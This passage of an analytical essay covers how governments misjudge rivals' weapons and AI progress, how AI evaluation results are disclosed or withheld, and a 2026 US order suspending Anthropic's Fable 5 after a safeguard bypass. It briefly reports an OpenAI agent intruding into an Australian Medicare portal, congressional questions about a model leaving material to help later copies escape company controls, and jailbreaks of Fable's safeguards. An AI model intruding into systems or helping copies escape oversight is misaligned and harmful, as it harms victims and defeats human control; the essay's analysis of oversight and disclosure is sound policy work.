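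American officials overestimated parts of the same programme. The Reagan administration accused the Soviets over "yellow rain", a supposed weapon made from fungal toxins, but CISSM concludes that the Soviets never produced such toxins. Davis wrote that intercontinental missiles carrying plague were ready to launch before 1985, but according to CISSM, American intelligence does not believe those missiles existed. An analyst who raised every estimate of Soviet biological weapons in response to the defections would have got some wrong.

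The two errors about Iraq are the most closely studied. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, reports that in November 1990 analysts did not expect Iraq to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium.

Twelve years later, their main evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme was its attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes could have gone into centrifuges for enriching uranium, but they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so its statement was very weak evidence. But most agencies also set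 aside the match with the declared rockets, which was strong evidence.

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb but hardly any information about Germany's progress. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Scientists on the American project worried that these physicists had started first and had their government's full support. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Allies did not find convincing evidence of how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, when an American mission seized papers in Strasbourg.

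### Which way do the errors go?

Three of the seven estimates were too low and four were too high, but these are famous cases and so a poor sample. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* provides a better sample by listing the errors in American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s, including obscure ones. Analysts underestimated military spending, medium bombers, uranium production and, early in the decade, manpower. They overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, fighter interceptors, the early stockpile of nuclear weapons, manpower late in the decade, heavy bombers, refuelling tankers and missiles.

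That makes four underestimates and eight overestimates. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur almost four times in ten. The errors are also not independent, since the tanker estimate followed from the bomber estimate. So the list is no evidence of systematic underestimation, and only weak evidence of systematic overestimation.

People may remember underestimates better because a rival often reveals them on a particular day, for example by testing an atomic bomb, which leaves radioactive debris that an aircraft can collect. Nobody announces an overestimate, and it took satellite photographs to establish that a rival had not built the expected 500 missiles.

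Analysts tend to overcorrect after a surprise. From October 1954 to March 1957, American analysts estimated that the first Soviet long-range missiles would become operational in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. The Soviets tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The analysts then moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast hundreds of missiles, which Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction.

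Mechanically correcting for past errors would have produced much the same mistake. In July 1948 analysts expected the Soviet bomb in five years, but it took about 14 months, less than a quarter of that time. In March 1957 the first missiles seemed about four years away. Someone who shortened that estimate by the same factor would have expected them in early 1958, but they came in 1961.

Iraq partly fits this pattern. The WMD Commission says the surprise of 1991 strongly influenced later estimates. Analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as further proof of concealment. But through the mid-1990s they judged that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, so the surprise of 1991 cannot fully explain their later estimates.

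The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggests that policymakers' views began to influence analysts unduly in 2002, citing how sharply that year's estimate departed from earlier ones. The Commission found no political pressure. Its full access to the documents is a strong reason to trust that finding. But it also relied on analysts' assurances that pressure had never changed their judgements, and people are not very good at noticing such influence on themselves.

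A surprise does not always lead to overcorrection, either. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb. The timing shocked Washington again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, even though officials there had known for four years that they had been wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb.

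### China's lag before and after DeepSeek-R1

American views of Chinese AI have gone through a similar cycle, but much faster. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said a new Huawei chip was years behind American ones, and took this as a sign that export controls were working. Her comment was about chips, but it encouraged the view that Chinese models would stay far behind too. The next month Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead in AI.

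Epoch AI later measured the lag since 2023 at between four and 14 months, so the two-year estimate was at least ten months too long. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was closer when he said in 2023 that the gap was a matter of months. But Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were about two years behind. He was well placed to know better, so American arrogance can't be the only explanation for the error.

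DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA-Diamond, against 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI per output token, and it published R1's weights and a description of the training method.

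This was strong evidence that a Chinese company could reproduce a new American technique within months, but much weaker evidence that China had caught up. OpenAI had announced a better model, o3, a month before R1 came out. R1 was also not a fair test of the export controls then in force, because DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia H800 chips, which American companies could legally sell to China until late 2023.

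The release should not have been such a shock. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and Schmidt said in December that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months. Many investors and officials apparently noticed this progress only in late January.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Like Sputnik, R1 set off an overreaction, though that probably wasn't his point. Nvidia's shares fell largely because investors feared that efficient Chinese models would reduce demand for its chips. Demand kept growing, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote at the time that DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei was a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but his estimate has held up better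 than the market's reaction.

Public estimates of the lag became much shorter after R1. In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese AI company, said it was down to three months in some areas. In June, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, put it at three to six months.

| Who and when | Lag claimed | Against later measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, May 2024 | 2 to 3 years | Far too long |
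| Amodei, January 2025 (V3) | 7 to 10 months | About right |
| Lee, March 2025 | 3 months in some areas | Too short as an overall figure |
| Sacks, June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Somewhat short overall, reasonable for hacking |
| US policymakers, before Kimi K3 | 6 to 12 months | About right |
| Axios, July 2026 | None | Far too short |

The last row shows the reaction to R1 repeated on a smaller scale. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. The article's headline was about China closing the gap. A fall in rank can exaggerate a change in lag, because several American companies may release similar models in the same month. Even so, a ranking taken just after a rival releases a model shows that rival at its strongest.

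Six statements are too few to prove a pattern, and they are the ones journalists happened to report. Most are hard to score. Lee did not specify which areas or tests he meant by "three months in some areas", so he could defend the claim against almost any later result. The table is reasonable evidence that opinion swung too far after R1, but it helps very little in deciding whose judgement to trust next time.

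### Underestimating everyone at once

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress as a whole. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

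These forecasters misjudged how fast the whole field moves, which is not evidence that America underestimates China. A forecaster can make that error and still judge the gap between two competitors correctly.

Suppose an official correctly believes that a rival is eight months behind, and expects domestic companies to reach a dangerous capability in 16 months. The official would then expect the rival to reach it in 24 months. If AI improves twice as fast as expected and the lag stays at eight months, domestic companies will reach it in eight months and the rival in 16. The official would have eight months less to prepare than planned, despite having judged the rival's lag correctly.

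The correction in this case is to move both dates earlier. An official who instead shortened the estimated lag would conclude that the rival was catching up, when it had only kept pace.

### What pushes estimates down

Analysts often assume that a rival works as they would. They based estimates of the Soviet bomb project on the American one, which was a poor comparison because the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had help from spies, German scientists and published American reports. A follower in AI has similar advantages, so the time an American laboratory needed to develop a technique is a poor guide to how long a Chinese one will need.

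But the same assumption can push estimates up. Manhattan Project scientists feared a large German effort partly because they were making one themselves. According to Davis, Soviet officials did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons, which it did in 1969. From about 1965 to 1971, American agencies also fed Moscow false information about American biological weapons, including a claim after 1969 that a secret programme continued. CISSM found no trace of this false information in the available Politburo papers, so Soviet officials may have misjudged the United States without it.

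There is better evidence that faith in export controls causes underestimation. Steury thinks it probably explains why analysts pushed the expected date of the Soviet bomb back to 1953. Even when controls work, analysts can underestimate a rival if they forget that it will look for substitutes. The Soviets learned to use ore with as little as 1% or 2% uranium, and DeepSeek learned to get more from weaker chips.

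Old evidence also contributed to the 1949 error, since the uranium surveys dated from before the war. Evidence about AI can be out of date within a few months, and so can an informed view, as Schmidt's reversal between May and December 2024 shows.

Secrecy lowered estimates of Soviet biological weapons and of Iraq's programme in 1990. In 2002 it raised estimates of Iraq's programme, because analysts had learned that Iraq was good at hiding things and took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Secrecy therefore makes estimates less accurate, but whether they are too low or too high depends mostly on what analysts already expected.

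Of these mechanisms, contempt for the rival has the least evidence. A CIA scientist of the time attributed the neglect of the calcium reports to hubris, but he meant the analysts' confidence in their own methods. It is very hard to show from documents that looking down on a rival changed an estimate.

### What pushes estimates up

Worst-case planning is the best-documented cause of overestimates. Garthoff describes analysts who thought it prudent to lean towards the most threatening plausible case, because an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. A planner may be right to prepare for the worst case, but problems arise when the analyst has already built it into the estimate and the planner, not knowing this, adds another margin.

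If the analyst doubles a best estimate of 100 missiles to be safe, and the planner doubles the result, the country prepares for 400. Garthoff adds that American preparations could influence what the Soviets built, which the estimates almost never took into account.

Budgets are a plausible cause, but a harder one to prove. The Air Force, which would operate America's own bombers and many of its missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles. In June 1961 it still expected the Soviets to have up to 1,450 long-range missiles by mid-1966, a number they reached in 1971. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave much lower figures. However, State Department analysts gave figures nearly as high as the Air Force's, even though their department did not buy missiles.

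In AI, the clearest commercial exaggeration comes from rivals' claims about their own systems, as DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks for V4 Pro showed. American companies have mixed incentives, because a close rival helps them argue against regulation or for export controls, but customers and investors like to hear that the lead is large. Without knowing what a company wants at the time, it is hard to tell whether to adjust its estimate of a rival up or down.

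### Corrections, and whether they work

The WMD Commission made 74 recommendations after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Most concern how agencies organise themselves, but a small team could adopt some of the simplest corrections in an afternoon. The evidence for these simple corrections comes from psychology experiments, forecasting tournaments and intelligence history, and nobody seems to have tested them on estimates of a rival's AI.

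The first way to correct for past errors is to write predictions down and score them. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, an analyst who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

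Scoring forecasts can show which methods improve them. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence. Scoring can also reveal unexpected errors. Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were quite accurate but too cautious, so telling them to be humbler would have made their forecasts worse.

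Scoring forecasts takes time. Suppose a team gives an 80% range for China's lag every quarter. After ten quarters, about eight of the ranges should have contained the truth. If five or fewer did, the ranges are very probably too narrow, since well-calibrated 80% ranges would do that badly only about 3% of the time. But ten quarters is two and a half years, by which time the models, the tests and most of the team will have changed. It helps to ask more and smaller questions, such as whether any open-weight model will finish The Last Ones in at least five of ten attempts by a given date. scaling01's forecast of when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of a claim others can check.

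Another correction is to have a second team argue the opposite case, but the best-known trial of this went badly. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of hawks from outside the agency, re-examine its evidence on Soviet strategy. The panel expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. People chosen because they disagree with an estimate may add a bias of their own.

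In experiments by Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups thought better when one member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. An agency might do best to ask staff privately for estimates, find those who sincerely think the lag is much longer or much shorter, and hear from both. It then doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the main team's estimate is too long or too short.

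New evidence did more than new arguments to correct the overestimates behind the bomber and missile gaps. CIA analysts lowered the bomber estimate after studying photographs of Soviet aircraft factories, and satellite photographs in 1961 ended the belief in a missile gap. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a rival can run them. A week of testing did more to settle how good Kimi K3 was at hacking than any second team could have by arguing.

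An easier habit is to ask what one would expect to see if the estimate were wrong. If analysts in 1947 had written down that heavy purchases of pure calcium would count against their view of Soviet uranium, they would have found it harder to dismiss the reports from Germany. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that people judged evidence less one-sidedly when they considered how they would have reacted to the opposite result, but telling them to be fair did little. There is less evidence that more elaborate versions work. Dhami and colleagues (2019) trained analysts to compare competing hypotheses in a formal grid, but many did not follow all the steps, and there was little sign that the method reduced bias.

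Analysts should describe the evidence they expect specifically enough that they could be proved wrong. An analyst who thinks that China is seven months behind could write that no Chinese model will match a given American one on a named set of tests within three months of the American model's release. If one does, the analyst should change the estimate before looking for reasons to distrust the tests.

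Finally, analysts should give their estimates as ranges. People tend to make ranges too narrow, so past errors are a better guide to the right width than an analyst's confidence. For China's lag, the spread in Epoch AI's record since 2023 is a better starting point than a single test's margin of error. Analysts can then narrow the range for a particular skill if they have direct evidence about it.

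An estimate that gives a range of dates can still be wrong. The 1948 estimate gave both an earliest date and a most probable one, and the Soviets tested a bomb about ten months before the earliest. Calling mid-1950 "remotely possible" left readers to assume that anything sooner was impossible. Adding even a rough probability that the bomb would come before mid-1950 would have forced the analysts to consider how that might happen, and they already had reports of the calcium shipments.

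## Deciding what to disclose and what to keep secret

An agency or company that holds an assessment must decide whether to publish it, share it privately with other governments or competitors, or withhold it. The decision is easier if each part is considered separately. A test of an AI system's hacking skill produces transcripts, perhaps some working attacks, a score and a conclusion about the danger. Criminals could use the working attacks the same day, but a hospital's security staff may badly need the conclusion, which may be only a sentence long.

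### What secrecy protects

Test questions are the easiest part of an evaluation to keep secret, because a tester can withhold them and still publish the scores. Transcripts of successful attacks should also be kept secret, because they show readers how to repeat the attacks.

A finding published without details helps attackers less than one published with them, but it can still help. CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 will assist with exploit development points criminals towards a useful model, though they could have learned this by asking the model for an exploit. A newly discovered way round a closed model's safeguards is more sensitive because the developer can still fix it, but the case for keeping it secret ends once the fix is in place.

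Publishing even a one-line conclusion can expose an intelligence source. When the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, it also told Moonshot that someone had found out about the Thai data centre. An agency with a single informant inside a rival's laboratory may be unable to publish any estimate safely.

Disclosure can also help rivals directly. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that shared safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, or may mainly help the side that is behind. They add that work on chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations can leak national-security information, and that a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built software. Competitors can also learn from an announcement that something is possible and worth attempting,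 though this matters much less once the model is on sale and they can try it themselves.

### What disclosure is for

Outsiders can correct only the figures they are allowed to see. For example, METR could replace Anthropic's "less than a factor of two" with 1.97 because Anthropic had shown it the unredacted report.

Defenders need published results because few of them can run such tests. A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that companies offering Chinese models to their customers have done little to fill the gap. According to the article, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, and it leaves risk assessment to the customer.

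Publishing evidence also makes restrictions easier to accept. The same official expects businesses and allied governments to see a ban on Chinese models as arbitrary if Washington does not show its reasons. Five Democratic senators made a similar argument about American models in August 2026, after the administration had made Anthropic cut off foreign users. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese alternatives. The senators belong to the opposition, and their argument would be stronger with figures on customers who had switched. Still, a buyer who has lost access once has an obvious reason to want a second supplier.

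Publishing assessments can also correct false beliefs about a race. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after Axios had declared America's AI lead gone, and it gave officials a specific reason to doubt that claim. Honest assessments will sometimes show that a rival is closer than people thought. If an agency publishes only reassuring results, readers will start to treat its silence as bad news.

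### Reading a company's silence

A developer may exaggerate a danger to advertise how powerful its model is, or play it down to avoid rules and costly safeguards. It can do either without publishing anything false, by choosing which results to release. To correct for this *selective disclosure*, a reader has to know what the developer stands to gain.

Suppose 100 models go through the imperfect test described earlier, and 20 of them are dangerous. The test flags 14 of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones. The other 86 models pass, including six that are dangerous. The table compares two invented publication policies.

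| | Developers avoiding rules | Developers advertising power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reassuring results published | 90% | 50% |
| Share of alarming results published | 50% | 90% |
| Alarming results among those published (true share 14%) | 8% | 23% |
| Chance that a model with no published result is dangerous | 49% | 10% |

Silence should worry a reader nearly five times as much in the first column as in the second. A published reassuring result implies a 7% chance of danger under both policies, because these developers choose only whether to publish and never alter a result. That assumption would not hold for a company that runs several tests and reports only its favourite result.

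A company's silence about details is harder to interpret. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for more information about their recent security incidents. They complained that neither company had released the relevant logs, The Next Web reported. One of the 23 questions to OpenAI was whether any model had left instructions or other material to help later copies escape the company's controls. A company could omit that information and still write an accurate summary of an incident.

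OpenAI and Anthropic both replied with some information, but neither met the standard that members of Congress had asked for, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A company has decent reasons not to publish raw logs, which may contain a victim's passwords or a reusable attack, but it can still let an outside evaluator read them and publish the findings. OpenAI did this with METR and Redwood Research, but only for one week of the Hugging Face incident.

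### CAISI's record

The American testing centre's decisions about secrecy are hard to follow, partly because much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

The former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. This account comes from one person, who wants faster publication. If it is right, the government had its own test results at about the time investors were panicking over R1, but did not release them.

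On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that brought the number of participating developers to five and allowed testing in classified settings. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. The agreements seem to have survived. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), a profile of the acting director who took over after the centre's head resigned in July, still lists all five companies as working with the centre.

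*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, attributes the deletion to White House officials, who wanted the page down while they finished an executive order on AI testing. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, instructed CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Testing continued internally.

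Two assessments nevertheless appeared in July. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

The next day Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary. Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI had reportedly been unable to publish its assessments, though he also cited its Kimi K3 assessment, published three weeks earlier. His main complaint was about tests of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to run these tests and publish the results "as appropriate", but Khanna said the results had stopped appearing.

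An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and by mid-October news reports were calling the centre by its new name, CAISSI. The order did not change any statute or require agencies to alter older documents, so anyone checking the centre's record has to search under both names.

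On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quoted two unnamed former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article also said the centre had stopped publishing research.

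### Which accounts fit together

The June instruction and the July reports are compatible if the instruction allowed exceptions or did not cover Chinese models. The halt is less likely to have ended by July, because officials had tied it to carrying out the June order and did not finish the testing framework that order required until August. Both July reports concern Chinese models, so an administration worried about American companies' secrets could publish them with little risk.

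Khanna's narrower complaint has the best documentary support. Earlier CAISI reports found that Chinese models were moving closer to the party's positions with each release, according to Just Security. CAISI went on publishing but dropped this subject from the full GLM-5.2 report, which gives its scope as capabilities, security and safeguards, with no mention of censorship (CAISI, 2026).

On 24 November, 16 days after the Associated Press article, NIST released the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies, so "stopped publishing its research" is too broad a description of the whole autumn. The guidance describes methods and does not assess any model. In late November, the centre's page listed no model assessment newer than July's, but the page was incomplete because it omitted the assessment of Kimi K3.

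A continuing halt is a more likely explanation than chance for the four-month gap in CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Just Security counts five such reports between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, or about one every four months. If reports came out at random at that rate, a four-month period would have none about a third of the time. But three of the five came out between roughly April and July 2026, and at that faster rate the chance falls to about 5%. The centre also had plenty of new Chinese models to test during the gap, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, a centre with no permanent director might have slowed down without being told to.

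By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful of reports. Developers would probably stop lending the centre unreleased models if it published everything it found, but people who rely on the public reports see Chinese models' faults in detail and American models mostly as a standard of comparison.

Both accounts of the reporting line describe control moving towards the White House, and they differ mainly on how formal the arrangement was. The change seems to have begun before the June instruction, as CNA reports a claim that the commerce secretary invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated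 Press article gives no example of an altered finding. The more immediate risk is that findings are never published, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

The government has also kept its testing procedure secret. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary framework it finished in August. Two months later, despite a September agreement, officials declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Keeping test questions secret keeps a test useful, but secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure, because companies cannot plan around rules they have not read and the public cannot tell whether officials followed them. If parts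 of the framework describe classified tests, the White House could release the rest.

### The British comparison

UK AISI publishes more often than its American counterpart and regularly names the American models it tests, but it also holds some results back. Its July 2026 study of open-weight models cites "internal testing conducted in 2025". Those results helped show how the lag had changed, but they came too late to warn defenders.

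British reports on the dangers of AI models have a gap that mirrors the one in American reports. They covered only American systems until 2026, when Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment, according to Just Security.

AI developers publish some of UK AISI's findings about their models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Reporting a vulnerability to the developer first gives the developer time to fix it before attackers hear of it, but also some control over what the public learns. CAISI may still have found vulnerabilities and reported them through classified channels. UK AISI also has a much larger budget and, by Transformer's count, more than three times the staff, so secrecy does not explain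 all of the difference in output.

### An intrusion in Australia

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, belatedly revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

A company can disclose an incident late because it knew and waited, or because it did not know, as with OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in. Setting a deadline for telling victims addresses the first problem. If the deadline starts only when the company finds out, it will do little good in the second case, where the company needs better monitoring.

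Delay in disclosing an AI agent's intrusion hurts the victim. If a health service keeps detailed access logs for 60 days and hears of an intrusion after 90, it may never establish which files the agent opened. It then has to warn everyone whose records might have been exposed, or warn nobody. The public can reasonably wait a little longer than the victim, because announcing an unrepaired flaw invites other attackers. It is sensible to tell the system's owner at once, and the public when the owner has fixed the flaw or a set date arrives, whichever comes first. The set date prevents a slow repair from being used to put off public disclosure indefinitely.

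### Between publishing and withholding

Graded access gives different readers different amounts of detail. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, so that the public could read the policy and cleared officials could also read the sensitive reasons for it. CAISI does something similar within government by letting specialists from several agencies take part in its evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. However, people who can read only the public version cannot tell whether it is a fair summary. An inspector who has read both versions could state publicly whether it leaves out anything that would change its conclusion.

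Evaluators can publish a preliminary summary before fuller testing, as they did for Kimi K3, and report scores without revealing private test questions.

Governments can share methods while keeping results to themselves. A ten-member network that includes the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China, completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements may suit even rivals. They cite an American decision in the early 1960s to give the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

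An agency can use a *sealed prediction* when publishing an estimate today would expose a source. It writes down the estimate, adds a long string of random characters and runs the text through a hash function, which turns any document into a short code. It publishes only the code. Years later it releases the full text, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed. Without the random characters, a rival could compute the codes for a few hundred likely sentences, such as "the lag is seven months", and look for a match.

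An agency could cheat by sealing many predictions and opening only the correct ones. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 sealed documents would cover every possible set of answers, so one would have all ten right. To prevent this, the agency should number its predictions and commit to opening all of them on fixed dates. Sealing lets outsiders score the agency's judgement later, but it gives defenders no warning before the predictions are opened.

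A developer may also not want to give a tester its model's weights, and the tester may not want to reveal its questions. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. One general approach is to run the model and the questions together in a sealed computing environment that neither side can inspect, and to release only the score.

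Even a score can leak information. If a model gets 61 of 100 questions right, and then 60 of 99 after the tester removes one, anyone who sees both scores knows that the model answered the removed question correctly. Limiting the number of runs or rounding the scores reduces the leak. Cheating is a bigger problem, because testers usually find it by reading transcripts, which this arrangement would also hide. The two sides would need to agree on a third party who could read the transcripts without passing them on.

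## Turning a capability warning into a government decision

An assessment, whether published or not, changes nothing until someone with power over the system acts on it. The warning has to reach an official who believes it, and the government needs legal authority to intervene and an available response short of a ban. In June 2026 American officials heard that users could trick Anthropic's Fable 5 into helping with hacking. Within about a day they had accepted the warning and found a legal power to use, but the measure they chose took the model away from everyone.

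People who study intelligence distinguish a *failure to warn*, in which analysts miss a danger or keep it to themselves, from a *failure to respond*, in which decision-makers hear a warning and do too little or too late. The American estimate that put the first Soviet atomic bomb in mid-1953 was a failure to warn. OpenAI's on-call staff failed to respond when they let an evaluation keep running after the alert of June 2026. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that the people who use intelligence make the crucial mistakes more often than those who collect or analyse it.

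The two failures can be hard to separate, because a vague warning makes a weak response more likely. In late June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the bulletin as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance urged boards and executives to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. A hospital director could learn from this that the threat was urgent, but not which system to fix first.

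Better tests help less when the steps after them are unreliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test catches 70% of dangerous systems and each of the four later steps (receiving the warning, believing it, having the authority to act, and having a usable option) works 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the government deals properly with only 29% of dangerous systems. Improving the test to catch 95% raises this to 39%, while keeping the old test and making each later step 95% reliable raises it to 57%. In practice the steps aren't independent, since an official with no usable option has less reason to believe the warning.

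### What the government knew before 12 June

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers did. It then added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with security agencies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court.

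On 17 April the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined a meeting between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). Bessent was worried about attacks on banks. He had no formal role in AI testing, but he became the main contact on Mythos. That month the White House also removed the new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, as Transformer reports.

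Another concern was who was using the model. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

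On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. In the preceding weeks, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CAISI also seems to have tested the model within days of the government's order, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. So the government had its own technical evidence before it intervened.

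### The order

The decisive warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House and then Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call about something else, and that Jassy stressed he was worried about every company's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback.

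By the next morning Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were discussing it with other senior officials. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Amodei then joined three calls and argued that this was a narrow bypass, much less serious than a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to act. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline.

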